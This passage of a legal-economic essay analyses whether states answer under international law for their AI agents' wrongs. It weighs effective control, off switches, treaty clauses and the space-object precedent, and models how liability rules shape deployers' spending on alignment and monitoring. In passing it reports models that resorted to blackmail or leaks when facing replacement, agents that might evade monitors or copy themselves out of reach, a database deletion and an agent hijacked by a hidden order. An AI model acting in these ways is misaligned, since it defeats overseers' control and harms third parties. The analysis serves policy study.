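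Attributing an agent to whoever provides its computing power can also identify the wrong party. If a ministry rents servers from a foreign cloud company, the company could cut the agent off as easily as the ministry could, yet nobody would call the agent the company's instrument. If the agent copies itself onto a stranger's machine, it no longer depends on the ministry's servers, although the ministry is still the reason it exists.

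### A switch as effective control

Maas and Olasunkanmi's most ambitious claim is that a state has effective control, within the meaning of Article 8, over any agent it can halt. They rely on the Tallinn Manual, a 2017 study by a group of experts on how international law applies to cyber operations. It is not binding, but governments and lawyers often consult it. As they present the manual's criteria, a state has effective control if it "determines the execution and course of the specific operation", can cause the activities that make up the operation, or can order activities already under way to stop. They conclude that these criteria fit because a state that runs an agent supplies its tools and internet connection and should be able to stop it at any moment.

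They acknowledge a difficulty with this. They want treaty-following agents because other agents may behave lawlessly, but it is odd to call an agent both lawless and under effective control.

They reply that states control people and machines in different ways, and that both are valid forms of effective control. A state can deter a militia by threatening to cut off its supplies, but it cannot halt the fighters in the middle of an attack as it could a machine. The authors only sketch this argument and leave the full version for later.

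The Tallinn Manual gives Maas and Olasunkanmi less support than they suggest. Its experts wrote that effective control includes *both* the ability to cause the activities and the ability to order them to stop. Maas and Olasunkanmi join the criteria with "or", which makes the power to stop sufficient by itself. They also omit the Manual's condition that the harmful activity be an integral part of the operation that the state directs.

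*Nicaragua* is a bigger obstacle. The judges treated the United States' power to cut off aid to the contras as only potential control, and wanted evidence that it had used that power to direct them. An off switch works much faster than a vote in Congress, but its speed is not evidence that anyone used it to direct the agent.

#### When nobody sees the act in time

An unused switch is even weaker evidence of control if nobody knew there was a reason to use it. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds. OpenAI could have stopped its agents throughout the break-in at Hugging Face, but its staff did not know about it until it was over. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) observes that cyber operations already run at speeds that strain meaningful human supervision. In such cases the switch is poor evidence that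 anyone controlled the act, but it is good evidence in a claim about due diligence, because a careful deployer would have arranged to learn of the danger in time.

The proposal's argument is much stronger when somebody is watching the agent. An officer who follows an agent's steps live, sees it approach a hospital's network and has a minute to stop it, but lets it continue, has made a decision about that very act. She resembles the naval officer who directs a boarding party by radio. A switch therefore seems to amount to control when a person has the knowledge and time to use it. This leaves out many of the cases that matter, because agents often exceed their instructions when nobody is watching.

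#### When the agent resists

Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which leading models facing replacement resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often despite direct commands not to. Such an agent might also hide its work from its monitors or move a copy of itself out of reach. If control depends on a working off switch, it would end at that point, and the state would answer for an obedient agent but not for one that had escaped.

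A government could also weaken the case against itself by not installing a switch. *Governing AI Agents* warns of a similar result in private law, where relying simply on control would let operators avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". A defender of the proposal could answer that the state had control when it launched the agent, but then attribution would rest on the decision to launch and would not require a switch.

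#### Control of the particular act

Article 8 requires control over the operation in which the wrong occurred. A switch that shuts down the whole agent has no special connection with any one operation. The customs ministry could have halted its agent during the forbidden login, but also during every lawful search before it. If the power to shut down an agent is enough, a state controls everything its agents do, and the requirement excludes nothing. The result would be very close to the ultra vires rule.

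A state might lend a rebel group fifty armed drones and keep a code that can disable them, while the rebels choose every target. If the power to halt the drones were effective control, each strike would be the state's act. That is hard to reconcile with *Nicaragua*, in which even choosing targets for the contras would not have been enough for attribution. A defender of the proposal could reply that rebels have aims of their own, whereas an agent works only for its deployer. This distinction is good, but it is a reason to treat the agent as part of the state whether or not the state can disable it.

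They also point out that the state writes the agent's prompts. That makes it easy to show that the state gave instructions, but instructions and control are separate grounds under Article 8, as Mačák also argues in writing about hackers working for states. Without control, a prompt would make the state answer only for what it asked for and, at most, for what was incidental to the mission.

### Adopting acts that have not happened yet

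Maas and Olasunkanmi call Article 11 potentially the most straightforward route to attribution. Under it, a state would declare, alone or in the treaty, that it adopts its agents' conduct as its own. They admit it is unclear whether a state can do this before the conduct occurs.

The wording suggests that a state cannot adopt conduct in advance. It must acknowledge and adopt "the conduct in question", and Iran's leaders knew what they were adopting when they adopted the occupation of the American embassy. A minister who signs a declaration months before an attack on a hospital has not made a choice about that attack.

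The promise can still be useful even if it is not an adoption. A state can undertake to answer for future acts that would not otherwise be attributable to it, just as a bank can guarantee a debt that does not exist yet. A treaty can be a more secure way than a declaration by one government to settle who can rely on the undertaking and whether a later government can withdraw it.

The proposal also suggests that a state might tacitly endorse what an agent has done by continuing to supply it with computing power. This is plausible only once officials know about the act, because a state that renews an agent's servers without knowing what it did has not adopted its conduct. If officials discover that an agent is inside a foreign registry and then renew its servers because the data is useful, their position is close to Iran's.

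### A plain clause, and the precedent of space objects

States could avoid most of these arguments with a treaty clause that makes each party answer for every agent it deploys. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest a version that covers "any AI system deployed under the jurisdiction or control of a state party". States are free to agree on this because, as the textbook chapter *State Responsibility* explains, a treaty's "tailor-made" system generally prevails over the general rules where they conflict. Brazil took a compatible position in a 2021 statement, reproduced by the NATO-accredited cyber-defence centre CCDCOE, when it applied the customary rules of attribution to cyberspace because no special rule existed. Milanovic would want a very good reason for a special rule, and there seems to be one here, since lawyers disagree about whether the general rules cover a machine's acts at all.

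Space law provides a precedent. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. For damage in space, the claimant must prove fault. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch, or lets someone launch from its territory or facility. If several states qualify, the victim's state can claim the full amount from any of them.

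In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, Cosmos 954, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. Canada did not have to show that anyone in Moscow had controlled the satellite as it fell. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, even when private companies carry them out. A similar rule for AI agents might have made the United States responsible for OpenAI's agents if they had broken into a foreign company.

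The precedent has limits. Rocket launches are rare and visible, and the launching state registers what it puts into orbit, whereas anyone with a computer can start an agent. The Liability Convention also makes a state pay for damage whether or not it broke a rule. An attribution clause would settle only whose act it was, so the claimant would still have to show that the act breached an obligation. A treaty about power grids would itself supply that obligation. For other harm, the parties would have to choose between attribution alone and liability for all damage.

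### What the clause would have to define

| Point to define | The choice | A case that turns on it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Registered models only, or also copies and any agents they enlist | An agent starts several thousand copies of itself |
| The deployer | Whoever sets the task, or also whoever supplies the servers | A ministry gives a contractor's agent a task |
| The end of deployment | When the state closes the project, or when the last copy stops | A copy is still running on a stranger's server a year later |
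| Hijacking | The state always answers, or only while it could have stopped the agent | A smuggler hides an order in an invoice |
| The obligations | This treaty only, or every duty the state owes | An agent leaves the power grid alone but shuts down a hospital |
| Proof | The claimant proves deployment, or the state must disprove it | The state holds the only records |

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) offers a useful model for deployment and proof. It would make deployment the trigger for state responsibility and rely on a record of which unit or commander configured and activated the system. It separates the question of deployment from whose system carried out the operation and who commanded the deployment, so a claimant can prove one without the others. But it defines the state's system as one under the state's "effective control", which would bring back the argument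 over control that a clause should avoid. Registration or ownership would be a simpler test. The clause should also prevent a state from gaining by keeping no record. For example, it could presume that a registered agent was acting for the state that registered it.

Agents that delegate work complicate the definition of an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that, for every act, the law must be able to trace any authority one agent passed to another. Maas and Olasunkanmi add that each agent in a team may judge its own step lawful even though the combined result breaks the treaty. The clause should therefore attribute the whole team's work to the state that started it, and require that the steps be judged together.

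A workable clause might make each party answer for every agent that its organs set to work, including copies and enlisted agents, even if the agent disobeyed or an outsider misled it. The responsibility could last while the agent used computers or passwords that the party supplied. In the customs example, it would cover the forbidden login, the flood of searches and the mistaken deletion. It would also cover the smuggler's hijack, because the agent was still running on the ministry's machines. If a copy escaped to a stranger's server, the state would answer only for its own lack of care, unless the parties chose the stricter rule for space objects, which holds the launching state responsible wherever they come down.

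Private agents are harder to include. The broadest version that Maas and Olasunkanmi mention would make a state responsible for any agent that breaks the treaty from its territory. That would give governments a strong reason to regulate private agents, but few would probably sign a treaty that made them responsible for agents run by any company or individual. A treaty could instead attribute to a state only the actions of its own agents and require due diligence over the rest.

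A treaty ordinarily creates rights only for states that join it. If a member state's AI agent shut down a hospital in a country outside the treaty, that country would have to rely on the general rules.

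## What each rule would lead a deployer to spend on alignment and monitoring

A liability rule gives whoever must pay for an agent's harm a reason to prevent it. A ministry that has to pay whenever its agent crashes a foreign registry saves money with every crash it prevents, but if the exporters bear the loss, the ministry's precautions benefit only other people. Economists therefore treat a liability rule as a price on the choices of whoever has to pay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, using the economist Steven Shavell's principle that liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm at the least cost.

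### One agent and two precautions

In this example with invented figures, a deployer runs an agent that has a 10% probability each year of causing harm valued at 100, so the expected loss (the harm multiplied by its probability) is 10 a year. Alignment work, meaning extra training and testing to make the agent act as intended, costs 2 a year and halves the probability. Live monitoring by someone who can stop the agent also costs 2 a year and halves whatever probability remains. Assume the harm always breaches an obligation, victims recover everything the deployer owes them, and the deployer considers only its own costs.

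| Precautions | Chance of harm | Total cost to everyone | Deployer's cost: ultra vires rule | Deployer's cost: effective control | Deployer's cost: due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Alignment only | 5% | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Monitoring only | 5% | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Both | 2.5% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4 |

The total cost is lowest with both precautions, because the second one costs 2 and prevents an expected loss of 2.5. Under the ultra vires rule, the deployer pays for every loss, so its cost equals the total cost and it buys both precautions. Forbidding the agent to do harm saves the deployer money only if the agent obeys.

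Under strict liability, the court does not have to decide which precautions were sensible. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, count this as an advantage because a company usually knows more than a judge about preventing its own wrongs. The advantage is especially large for alignment, where methods change quickly. If someone invents a technique that costs 1 and halves the remaining loss from 2.5 to 1.25, the deployer has a reason to buy it before any court knows about it.

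The economic case for making a principal pay predates AI agents. *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) asks when a business should be liable for its agents' wrongs and when the agents alone should pay. The choice hardly matters if an employee can pay any judgment and the two sides can easily agree on who bears the risk. But if the employee is too poor to pay, holding him alone liable leads him to take too little care, and the business grows too large because strangers bear part of its costs.

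An AI agent is the extreme case of a defendant that cannot pay damages, because it owns nothing. *Governing AI Agents* also questions whether ordinary incentives and enforcement will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Liability therefore has to influence the people behind the agent.

Those people may belong to different companies. If only the developer can do the alignment work, a deployer that already monitors should be willing to pay up to 2.5 a year for a better-aligned model, which covers the work's cost of 2. But if buyers cannot tell a well-aligned model from a poorly aligned one, the developer has little reason to spend the money, and the deployer buys monitoring alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a party with no exposure to liability will invest too little. Letting the deployer recover some of its losses from the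 developer could fix this.

### A reward for not watching

Suppose the deployer is liable only for what it effectively controls, and that live monitoring with the ability to stop the agent gives it control. This is plausible if the person monitoring has the knowledge and time to intervene. The deployer then owes no damages if it does not monitor. Alignment work alone costs it 2 and saves it nothing, while monitoring makes it liable. It therefore spends nothing on either precaution, and the victims bear the full 10.

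The result would be no better if the test did not count monitoring as control. The deployer would then never be liable in this example, so it would still have no reason to spend on alignment or monitoring.

Deployers also suffer losses of their own, as PocketOS did when an agent deleted its database. Suppose each accident costs the deployer 100 and the victims another 100. With no liability, the deployer would buy both precautions to protect itself. Under the effective-control test, monitoring would make it liable for the victims' expected loss of 2.5. Its total expected cost would then be 9 with both precautions but 7 with alignment work alone, so it would stop monitoring, which is a worse result than under no liability.

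Sykes noticed a similar weakness in the American test for whether a worker is an employee, which depends partly on how much control the parties agreed the employer would have. An employer could escape liability by agreeing not to control the worker, so Sykes thought the employer's ability to control the worker mattered more than the agreement. That approach would suit AI agents, but the International Court of Justice did not take it in *Nicaragua*.

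Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, criticise the wider rule that a business answers for its employees but not for independent contractors. They argue that it discourages businesses from controlling their workers, even when that is the best way to prevent harm, and encourages them to hire contractors too poor to pay damages. A deployer could similarly hand its agent to a small company with few assets and stop supervising the work.

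Freedom from liability does not always mean less control, however. Arlen and MacLeod's *Torts, Expertise, and Authority* models American health insurers that review doctors' decisions and can refuse to pay for a treatment. These insurers usually avoid liability for the doctors' negligence because the doctors are contractors. They still intervene because cheaper treatment saves them money. In the model, they may intervene too much while doctors invest too little in their own expertise. Making the insurer liable for negligence improves the result when doctors cannot pay the damages. An AI deployer might likewise keep the controls that save it money and drop those that protect only strangers.

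*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would reverse the incentive by making loss of control create liability instead of ending it. It proposes a law modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes keepers of dangerous species liable without fault. A user who knew that an agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be liable for the harm. The knowledge requirement is a weakness because it gives users a reason not to test their agents. The proposal partly addresses this by suggesting that an agent without safeguards could count as dangerous.

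### The value of supervision

A deployer can avoid overall control only by giving up general supervision, such as helping to plan the work and reviewing its progress. If the test applies and the deployer keeps supervising, it bears every loss, so it buys both precautions and pays 6.5. It will accept that cost if it values supervision at more than 6.5. A company that needs to check the quality of its agent's work probably values supervision at well over that amount.

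The result is much worse below the threshold. If supervision is worth 4 to the deployer, it gives supervision up to avoid a bill of 6.5. The deployer loses that 4 and no longer has a reason to buy either precaution, so the victims bear an expected loss of 10. Together, the deployer and the victims are 14 worse off than if the agent were supervised and harmless, although supervision with both precautions would have cost only 6.5.

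If this threshold makes a state answer for every abuse by a militia it supervises, the state may give up general influence over the fighting that it would otherwise want to keep. That would remove one of the few restraints on the militia. This objection is stronger against effective control, because a sponsor can easily stop directing individual operations while keeping most of its influence.

### Precautions that a court can check

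Under the due diligence rule, a deployer that takes reasonable care does not pay for the harm that remains. If the court requires both precautions and makes a careless deployer pay for the whole loss, the deployer buys both. It spends 4 on them, and the victims bear the remaining harm of 2.5. The total is the same as under the ultra vires rule, but it is divided differently between the deployer and the victims.

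This depends on what the court can verify. Arlen and Kraakman think courts can assess a camera or a tape recorder more easily than human effort. A court could probably establish whether a deployer installed a logging system and a stop button, but would find it harder to judge whether anyone was watching or whether the alignment work was good. If the court can verify only the monitoring, the deployer spends 2 on monitoring and skips the alignment work. The victims bear 5, and the total rises to 7. A deployer under this rule also has no reason to adopt the new technique from the earlier example until courts start to require it.

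Due diligence can also lead deployers to run too many agents. Suppose the agent's work is worth 5 a year to the deployer and nothing to anyone else. The deployer runs it because its own cost is only 4, even though the total cost is 6.5. It would not run the agent under the ultra vires rule. But if the work is also worth 3 to other people, running the agent is worthwhile, and the ultra vires rule would prevent it.

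Some recent writers prefer a fault-based rule. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence law for companies that develop and release foundation models, the versatile models that agents run on. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reports that many scholars doubt whether existing liability rules can cope with opaque and unpredictable systems. But unpredictability is a poor reason to leave the loss with the victims, because the deployer in the example would then spend nothing on alignment or monitoring, although spending 4 would prevent an expected loss of 7.5.

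A state that escapes attribution may still owe due diligence, which softens the effect of the effective-control test. But international law requires compensation only for injury that the breach caused. A deployer with good alignment and no monitoring would therefore owe only the 2.5 in losses that monitoring would have prevented, for a total of 4.5. If it monitored, it would have effective control and pay 6.5, so it would still choose not to monitor. It would buy both precautions if failing to monitor made it pay for the whole loss.

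### Harm that nobody traces

The ultra vires rule loses much of its force if victims often cannot find out whose agent harmed them. Let p be the probability that they trace the harm and make a successful claim. The deployer then expects to pay 10p with neither precaution, 2 + 5p with one, and 4 + 2.5p with both:

| Value of p | Neither | One | Both | What the deployer buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
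| 0.3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.75 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | One |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6.5 | 6.25 | Both |

The first precaution is worth buying only if p is above 0.4, and the second only if p is above 0.8. Due diligence can improve on this when p is between those values, because a deployer that takes both precautions owes nothing. Its cost stays at 4, so it buys both as soon as p exceeds 0.4. This result again assumes that the court can verify the precautions and makes a careless deployer pay for the whole loss.

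Limited assets have the same effect as a low chance of being traced. A company worth 30 cannot pay more than 30. Even if victims trace every accident, it expects to lose 3 with neither precaution and 3.5 with one, so it buys neither. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged careful deployers less.

A victim who does not know whose agent caused the harm has nobody to sue under either fault-based or strict liability. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers how to tell individual AI agents apart for liability purposes. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a court might hold developers liable if they hide an agent's existence or whom it works for. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), a fault-based approach works best when a court can reconstruct how a person and an AI system planned the act together. When that evidence is missing, strict liability serves victims better.

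### When monitoring produces the evidence

So far, p has been the same whether or not the deployer monitors. In practice, monitoring creates records that a victim or a prosecutor may later obtain. Arlen and Kraakman show that strict liability can therefore discourage monitoring. Their example is a securities firm that records its brokers' telephone calls. The recordings deter some fraud but also help the authorities prove the fraud that still happens.

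They illustrate this with a firm whose employees commit five wrongs if nobody monitors them, and the authorities detect one in five. With monitoring, the employees commit three, but the authorities detect half of them. The firm therefore expects to pay one fine without monitoring and one and a half with it, plus the cost of monitoring. A larger fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

The deployer in the invented example can face the same problem. Suppose victims trace half of all harm to the deployer without monitoring, and all of it with monitoring. With alignment work alone, the deployer expects to pay 2.5 in damages. Monitoring halves the chance of harm but doubles the chance that victims trace it, so expected damages stay at 2.5 and the deployer saves nothing by spending 2 on monitoring.

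A company's monitoring records can hurt it. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI decided to let a run continue after an alert, and a company without alerts would have had no record of such a decision.

Monitoring deters the employees in Arlen and Kraakman's example because they fear punishment, but it protects people from an AI agent mainly by letting someone stop the agent. Arlen and Kraakman accept that a firm may have a reason to monitor under strict liability if monitoring also prevents wrongs directly. But monitoring has to be very effective at prevention to outweigh the added liability from the evidence it creates. In the example, it would have to prevent more than nine-tenths of the remaining harm before the deployer gained by adding it to the alignment work.

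Records can also help a deployer. They may show that an outsider hijacked the agent or, under a due diligence rule, that the deployer took care. *AI Agents and the Law* notes that good practice can sometimes protect against liability. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that a legal duty is usually better than strict liability at encouraging monitoring, while strict liability is usually better at encouraging other preventive measures. For AI agents, this suggests strict liability to encourage alignment work and a specific duty to monitor.

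### Logging duties and credit for reporting

One solution is to require every deployer to keep logs, whether or not anyone watches the agent live. If victims can use those logs to trace all harm, the deployer can no longer avoid detection by not monitoring. The deployer's cost is 7 with alignment alone and 6.5 with both alignment and monitoring, so it pays for both.

The logging duty needs its own penalty. A deployer that broke the duty could go back to a cost of 4.5, with alignment work alone and an even chance that victims would trace the harm. That would save it 2 a year, so the expected penalty has to be higher than 2 a year. Inspectors can check for missing logs before any accident, which makes this duty easier to enforce than a duty to align an agent well.

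Another solution would let companies keep their monitoring records out of court. Many American states had adopted such a privilege for environmental audits by the end of 1996. Arlen and Kraakman object that the privilege prevents the authorities from using the evidence against the employees responsible. The objection is stronger for AI agents, because the deployer's logs may be the only evidence a victim can use.

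Arlen and Kraakman prefer high penalties with a large reduction for firms that monitor and report. In the example, a reduction alone would never lead the deployer to pay for both alignment work and monitoring. If its bill for each reported accident fell from 100 to below 50, it would start monitoring but drop the alignment work, because the smaller bill would not justify both.

Raising the penalty for silence works better. Suppose a deployer that does not monitor or report pays 200 when victims trace the harm, while one that does both pays 100. Since victims trace only half of the unreported harm, the deployer's cost is again 10 with neither precaution, 7 with alignment alone and 6.5 with alignment and monitoring, so it buys both. After an accident, reporting costs 100 for certain, while silence has an even chance of costing 200. These are equal on average, so a penalty slightly above 200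 would make reporting cheaper.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) points out that self-reporting schemes also save the authorities the cost of detecting people who report themselves. *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) models a manager who may commit a crime and a board that decides whether to investigate. In this model, reducing the company's penalty can increase reporting and deter the manager more, if the reduction is in the right range.

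Coffee (2022) writes that, in practice, companies rarely report their own misconduct despite the legal incentives, and that courts impose penalties companies can easily absorb. Even record fines seldom affect a company's share price. Generous credit for reporting may therefore achieve little if the penalty for not reporting is too small.

These schemes are also harder to use between states. The International Law Commission treats compensation as making up for a loss, not as punishment, so a court could not ordinarily charge a state 200 for harm of 100. A treaty could allow such a penalty, but states might more readily accept a duty to keep logs and a presumption against any state that had not kept them.

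### Do states respond to these prices?

A ministry does not maximise profit, and the officials who deploy an agent rarely pay for the harm themselves. The money usually comes from the treasury, perhaps under a later government. A state may also refuse to pay. The United States never paid the reparation that the International Court of Justice ordered in *Nicaragua*, and Albania took more than forty years to settle the Corfu Channel award. The Soviet Union paid about half of what Canada claimed for the satellite that fell there. A government that expected to pay half of every loss would buy only one of the two precautions in the example.

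Besides owing compensation, a state that answers for an attack may face countermeasures, lose foreign aid or embarrass its allies, and governments seem to care about these consequences. Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell (2015), in *Governments, Informal Links to Militias, and Accountability*, found more than 200 informal relationships between governments and militias. Weak democracies and countries receiving aid from democracies were particularly likely to have them. Their explanation is that informal links help governments avoid accountability for violence.

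This suggests that states respond to the prospect of being held responsible, although the pattern may have more to do with donors than with courts. It also shows that they may respond by hiding their involvement instead of taking more care. If a ministry can hide its connection with an agent for 1 a year, it has little reason to spend 4 on precautions and expect another 2.5 in damages. The CIA tried to hide its role in mining Nicaragua's ports in 1984 by telling the contras to claim responsibility.

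A ministry can also try to avoid the ultra vires rule by paying an ordinary company to run the agent. Victims would then have to prove that the state gave instructions for the conduct or had effective control over it. To preserve the state's incentive to spend on alignment and monitoring, a treaty would have to cover agents that a state runs through contractors as well as those it runs itself.

A government can more directly encourage its own ministries to be careful by taking compensation out of the budget of the ministry that ran the agent and making someone there responsible for the logs. Arlen and Kraakman similarly suggest supplementing a large company's liability with incentives for individual managers, who bear much of the cost of precautions but do not directly pay the company's damages.
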